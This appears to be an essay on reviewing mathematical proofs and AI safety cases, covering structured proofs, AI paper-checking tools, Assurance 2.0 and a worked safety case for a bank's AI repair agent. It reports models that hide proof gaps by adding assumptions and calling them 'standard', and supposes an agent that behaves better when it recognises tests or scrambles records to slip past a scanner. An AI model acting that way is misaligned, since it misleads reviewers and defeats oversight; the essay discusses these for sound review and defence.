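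The opening of Spivak's proof, read literally, can be false, because an interval may consist of a single point. Step 1 avoids this problem and shows why a and b are chosen. Spivak also uses the mean value theorem without naming it. The theorem requires a continuous function, and steps 2.1 and 2.2 show that f is continuous. The condition holds here but might not in a research paper, and citing a result outside its conditions is one of the dangerous kinds of step described earlier.

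Lamport's first structured version, without the steps under 2, took up about 40% more space than Spivak's. Deciding how far to expand also takes the writer time. In *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, 2022), Lamport advises writers to expand a proof until everything seems obvious "and then go one level deeper". Three students report in the same article that when they formalised a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, the difficulties were often in lemmas that had looked straightforward. They had to rethink their definition of a register machine, a simple model of a computer, five times.

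The evidence for structured proofs is mostly Lamport's own experience. He once rediscovered an error in a well-known topology textbook only by writing out the proof in this form. Another mathematician tried the same exercise and failed, then found the error after hours of work while typing up his attempt for Lamport to read. So the format helps, but the writer still has to be careful. Lamport developed it for proofs about algorithms, where omitting a condition, such as the requirement that a set is not empty, can mean a serious bug. A reviewer of a safety case should therefore be slower than a mathematician to dismiss a slip as harmless.

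### Counterexamples and boundary cases first

It is often useful to try to refute a claim before reading its proof, because one counterexample shows that the claim is false even if the reviewer hasn't found the faulty line. The obvious cases to try first are 0, 1, the empty set, the smallest allowed n and cases where two quantities are equal. A reviewer who tried these would have found the error in the threshold theorem that fails when log ℓ = 0.

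AI has made such searches cheap. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 arXiv papers from January 2025 to July 2026. The study graded each paper by severity:

| Result | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% |
| Edge case (literal gap, clear intent) | 28% |
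| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% |
| Major error (a central claim needs reworking) | 6% |

About 9% of the papers with a counterexample had a major one. This is one of the few estimates of how often a false statement is seriously false. It covers only errors that an AI model could find in main theorems, and the model also graded how serious they were.

The share of papers with major errors fell to 1.5% (two of 137) among those from August and September 2026. If the true rate had stayed at 6%, a result that low would happen about 1% of the time. Most likely, some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Some of the newer papers are also partly AI-written, and a model may have trouble finding errors in arguments like its own.

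Searching for counterexamples to a true claim won't reveal that its proof is wrong. No map could have refuted the four-colour theorem, but running Kempe's colouring method on small maps would have exposed the flaw in its double swap. Reviewers should therefore look for counterexamples to the lemmas and the method as well as the final claim.

Random tests can also miss whole areas of an argument. Klein and colleagues tried them on a formal description of part of the programming language Racket, which already had a thorough set of hand-written tests. Simple random tests found three new errors, but 10,000 of them together left 20 of the description's 30 rules unused. When the team steered the tests towards those rules, they found six more errors, including four in Racket itself that had gone unnoticed through years of use. Steering the tests required 259 lines of supporting code, which had many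 errors of its own. Anyone who reports that a step passed its tests should also report which cases the tests reached.

### AI checks of drafts

In November 2025, members of the programme committee for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an AI check of their papers before the submission deadline. Woodruff explains in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the check was optional and the committee did not see the results. Authors could therefore learn about a serious error without harming their chances of acceptance.

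*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the tool. One AI agent divides a paper into sections and gives the harder ones more computing time. Other agents review each section, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web to catch invented references. The team wanted to avoid simply running a model many times, because that can produce too many possible problems to check. If each run lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical one, someone has to check about 100 possible problems from ten runs to find one critical error.

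They tested this version on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. It found 26 of the errors, whereas a single run of the same underlying model found 16. They did not report a false-alarm rate for this test. All 29 errors had already led to corrections or retractions, so the tool may do worse on errors that nobody has noticed.

In the STOC trial, 124 authors answered a survey, and 11.6% said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took over an hour to fix. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes one author who said the tool had found a bug that made the whole proof incorrect. The author called the bug "embarrassingly simple" and said it had escaped notice for months.

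The survey shows the tool can find serious gaps, but 11.6% is not an error rate, because authors whom the tool had helped may have been more willing to answer, and a gap that takes an hour to fix may still be minor. Only 55.8% said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. A larger trial before the machine-learning conference ICML found theory gaps of this size for 35.4% of respondents whose papers included theory. Its satisfaction figures are less reliable. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but the later paper reports 90.7%.

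In a small trial reported in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. With so few flags, the true share of correct flags could be as low as 55%. The method is still attractive because a specific objection, such as a lemma that fails for n = 2, takes only minutes to verify, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

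An AI check that finds no errors is evidence that a paper is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on what share of errors the checker misses. Suppose 10% of papers have a fatal error and the checker never flags a sound paper. If it catches 90% of fatal errors, a paper it passes has a 1.1% chance of containing one. If it catches 60%, the chance is 4.3%.

People still need to judge severity. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that AI models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, because either may involve only a couple of symbols. Most errors that are found can be fixed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that four days after releasing its mathematics papers in October, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn only the three mentioned earlier.

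AI models can also hide a gap while appearing to fill it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which models must try to prove false statements. Some models add an assumption, or change the meaning of a concept, and call the change "standard". Asking a model to refute a step is therefore safer than asking it to confirm the step. If the model supplies a longer proof, the reviewer should check that the proof establishes the original statement.

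Formalisation produces false leads too. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says that Google DeepMind has used AI to formalise about 28,000 papers, and that 1,109 of the records mark a key claim as refuted. DeepMind warns that a mismatch doesn't mean the paper is wrong, and AI agents reviewed the work without contacting the papers' authors. Some of the refuted statements may be misformalisations, so reviewers should treat each mark as a reason to check the claim.

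### Assurance 2.0

Safety cases need different treatment because many of their steps rest on evidence that can't be replaced by proof. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method of writing and reviewing safety cases that considers separately whether the conclusion follows, how good the evidence is, and what doubts remain. Barrett and colleagues applied it to the cyberattack case described at the start.

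A reviewer judges the logic by supposing that every sub-claim is true and asking whether the claim above them must then be true. If not, the developer has to add what is missing. In the cyberattack case, the developer would have to turn the word "only" into a separate sub-claim, "There is no third way for the system to add to cyber risk," and it would then be plain that this needs support.

A reviewer judges the evidence by asking how likely the same result would be if the sub-claim were false. Suppose a harmless system passes the two-day trial 95% of the time, but a system that helps attackers passes it 60% of the time, because two days is too short to learn to use the system. A pass then raises the odds that the system is harmless by a factor of only 1.6. If only 10% of harmful systems passed a two-month trial, the factor would be 9.5. The logic of the case is the same with either trial,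 so a reviewer who gave the case a single overall grade could miss the difference.

Reviewers record every defeater and what happened to it. They may refute it, or the developer may change the system or the argument to deal with it. Otherwise, it stays in the case as an explicit residual doubt, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. A visible list of the Nimrod's open hazards would at least have made it harder to mistake the work handed over for finished work.

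Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic, how likely they are to be justified, and the effort needed to resolve them. They also found that reaching 95% confidence in a fragment with just seven components required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers can often justify such figures, but think that trying to estimate them improves the case. A developer could also make a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of harm above a certain size, and support it better.

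Their study shows that reviewers can apply Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, but they did not compare it with an ordinary review, so the study doesn't show that the method finds more fatal gaps. AI developers also have no agreed standard for how much work is enough, whereas car makers can consult ISO 26262, which sets out how much rigour a given level of risk requires.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

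Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod team fit this description well. Leveson thought engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that this criticism applies to "paper safety", and that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

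Using Assurance 2.0, Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing challengers whose job is to find flaws, including some from outside the company. This should help because challengers succeed by finding reasons the case might fail, while its author wants it accepted. But a developer can choose friendly challengers, or fill the record with doubts that are easy to answer.

A developer could test its challengers by planting faults in a copy of the case. Suppose the challengers find 12 of 20 planted faults, along with 6 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the case had about 10 real faults, and about 4 remain undiscovered. Real faults are probably harder to find, since the authors overlooked them, so 4 is likely an underestimate. Even so, this estimate would be better evidence than the number of defeaters on a list.

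### What spot checks can show

A reviewer who can't check everything may check a random sample. Suppose an argument has 200 routine steps, and the reviewer works out 60 of them and finds none fatal. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the rate of fatal steps could still be as high as about 3/60, or 5%. At that rate, about 7 of the other 140 steps would be fatal.

We can also calculate this directly. If exactly 7 of the 200 steps are fatal, the chance that all of them fall outside the sample is

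(140/200) × (139/199) × … × (134/194) ≈ 8%

That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out. The chance is much higher when there are fewer fatal steps:

| Fatal steps among the 200 | Chance that a random sample of 60 includes none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 7 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.05% |

Sampling is good at exposing a bad argument. If one step in ten is fatal, a reviewer who checks 60 of 200 steps will almost certainly find one. But sampling can't certify a long chain, because a single fatal step is enough to break it. To have a 95% chance of catching a single fatal step, the reviewer would have to check 190 of the 200. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fatal step they read. If they recognise only 60% of them, a sample of 60 will catch a single fatal step 18% of the time.

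Looking at more arguments by the same author doesn't help much. A reviewer would have to see about 3,000 harmless steps to rule out a rate of one fatal step in 1,000. Even at that rate, nearly one in five 200-step arguments would have a fatal step.

Spot checks are still worth doing if the reviewer picks the steps after the author has finished, because the author then can't take extra care over only the steps that will be checked.

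### A safety case with ten steps

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to repair its software during a 90-day trial. The agent works in a closed environment that contains customer records. The bank's safety case has ten steps, and its top claim is that the agent is very unlikely to leak those records. The table lists the steps in the order a reviewer might deal with them, starting with those that the top claim depends on and that are quick to check.

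| Step in the case | Load | Time to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Only one in 5,000 outgoing files that contain records gets out | Whole claim | Minutes | Expand |
| 4. None of the 12 approved network addresses passes data to outsiders | Whole claim | Hours | Expand |
| 2. All network traffic goes through one gateway | Whole claim | Hours | Test |
| 3. The gateway blocks every address that isn't approved | Whole claim | A day | Test or prove |
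| 6. Staff wrongly release only 1% of flagged files | Whole claim | A week | Test |
| 5. A scanner fails to flag only 2% of files that contain records | Whole claim | A week | Test |
| 1. Records can leave only over the network or in files that staff copy out | Whole claim | No clear end | Add a second leg |
| 8. Nobody changes the agent, gateway or scanner during the trial | Whole claim | Impossible in advance | State as an assumption |
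| 9. Logs would reveal a leak within an hour | Limits the damage | A day | Test later |
| 10. The agent has never tried to leak records in tests | Little | Weeks | Record as weak evidence |

Reviewers can roughly order the steps by dividing the chance that each one hides a fatal gap by the hours needed to check it. Suppose step 4 has a 10% chance and takes 2 hours, while step 5 has a 30% chance and takes 40 hours. Step 4 scores 5 percentage points per hour and step 5 scores 0.75, so the reviewer should check step 4 first, even though step 5 is more likely to hide a fatal gap.

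Step 7 looks like simple arithmetic. The bank multiplied the scanner's 2% miss rate by the staff's 1% miss rate and got 0.02%, or one in 5,000. That would be right if a file had to get past both. But staff look only at files the scanner flags, so a file the scanner misses goes straight out. The true figure is 2% + (98% × 1%), or about 3%, 150 times higher. The reviewer could have caught the error just by asking what happens to a file the scanner doesn't flag.

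For step 4, the reviewer writes out the reasons as Lamport would:

- 4.1. The bank runs 11 of the addresses, and outsiders can't reach them. *Reason: the network team tested this last month.*
- 4.2. The twelfth, a public library of software, lets the agent download files but not upload them. *Reason: none given.*

Because no reason is given, the reviewer checks the library's website and finds that it accepts uploads from anyone with an account. The bank can repair the gap by blocking uploads at the gateway. The bank's engineers thought of the library as a place to get software, so they never asked what the agent could send there, and the gap arose without anyone lying or miscalculating.

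Steps 2, 3, 5 and 6 are about how equipment and people behave, so the bank has to test them. It could also prove step 3 for the gateway's software, since the claim is narrow and precise. Step 5's figure of 2% comes from one miss in 50 test files, so the true rate could be over 10%. The test files also contained records in plain text, but an agent trying to leak records could scramble them first. The next test should use files from someone trying to beat the scanner.

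Checking can't show that the list in step 1 is complete. A challenger might point out that error reports go automatically to a software supplier, but there could be other routes that nobody thinks of. The bank can instead add a second leg by filling the environment with invented customer records, so that a leak would harm no customer, whichever route it took. This leg doesn't depend on steps 1 to 7, but it does depend on the invented records containing no real data. That step looks routine too, and the bank has to check it, because the program that generates the records might copy parts of real ones.

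Step 8 is a promise about the future, so the bank should state it as an assumption and say what happens if it fails. For example, the bank could pause the trial after any change to the agent, gateway or scanner until someone has reviewed the affected steps. The argument depends little on step 10, because the gateway and scanner are supposed to work even if the agent tries to leak records. An agent that recognises tests might also behave better in them.

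### Is full expansion too slow?

One objection is that expanding every step takes too long and buries the important doubts under trivial ones. At two hours a step, expanding 200 steps would take one person ten weeks. One of Lamport's referees called his detailed proofs "very tedious" and complained that they didn't separate trivial manipulations from surprising ones. The AI-written proofs in First Proof similarly buried their crucial steps.

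The objection holds if every step is expanded at the same level. Lamport avoids this by putting the detail at lower levels of the outline, where readers can skip it, and another referee of the same paper found that this made long proofs easier to read. A safety case can do the same. Its first page can list the unresolved doubts about steps that the conclusion depends on, with the routine detail further down.

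Reviewers also don't have to expand every step, but they can misjudge which ones matter, so random spot checks are useful. In a 200-step case, a reviewer might expand the 20 steps the argument seems to depend on most, then check 20 of the others at random. This would take two weeks, instead of ten for all 200. If any of the random 20 were fatal, the ranking would be unreliable and the reviewer would have to expand more steps. If none were, up to about 14% of the other steps could still be fatal, so the developer would need to record the remaining steps as unchecked.

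Deductive steps are quickly becoming easier to check. Lamport wrote in 2011 that it would be decades before a machine-checked proof was as easy to write as a careful informal one, but AI agents now formalise thousands of papers. Checking steps such as 1 and 8 in the bank's case will stay slow and uncertain, because they are about what people have failed to think of and what they will do later.
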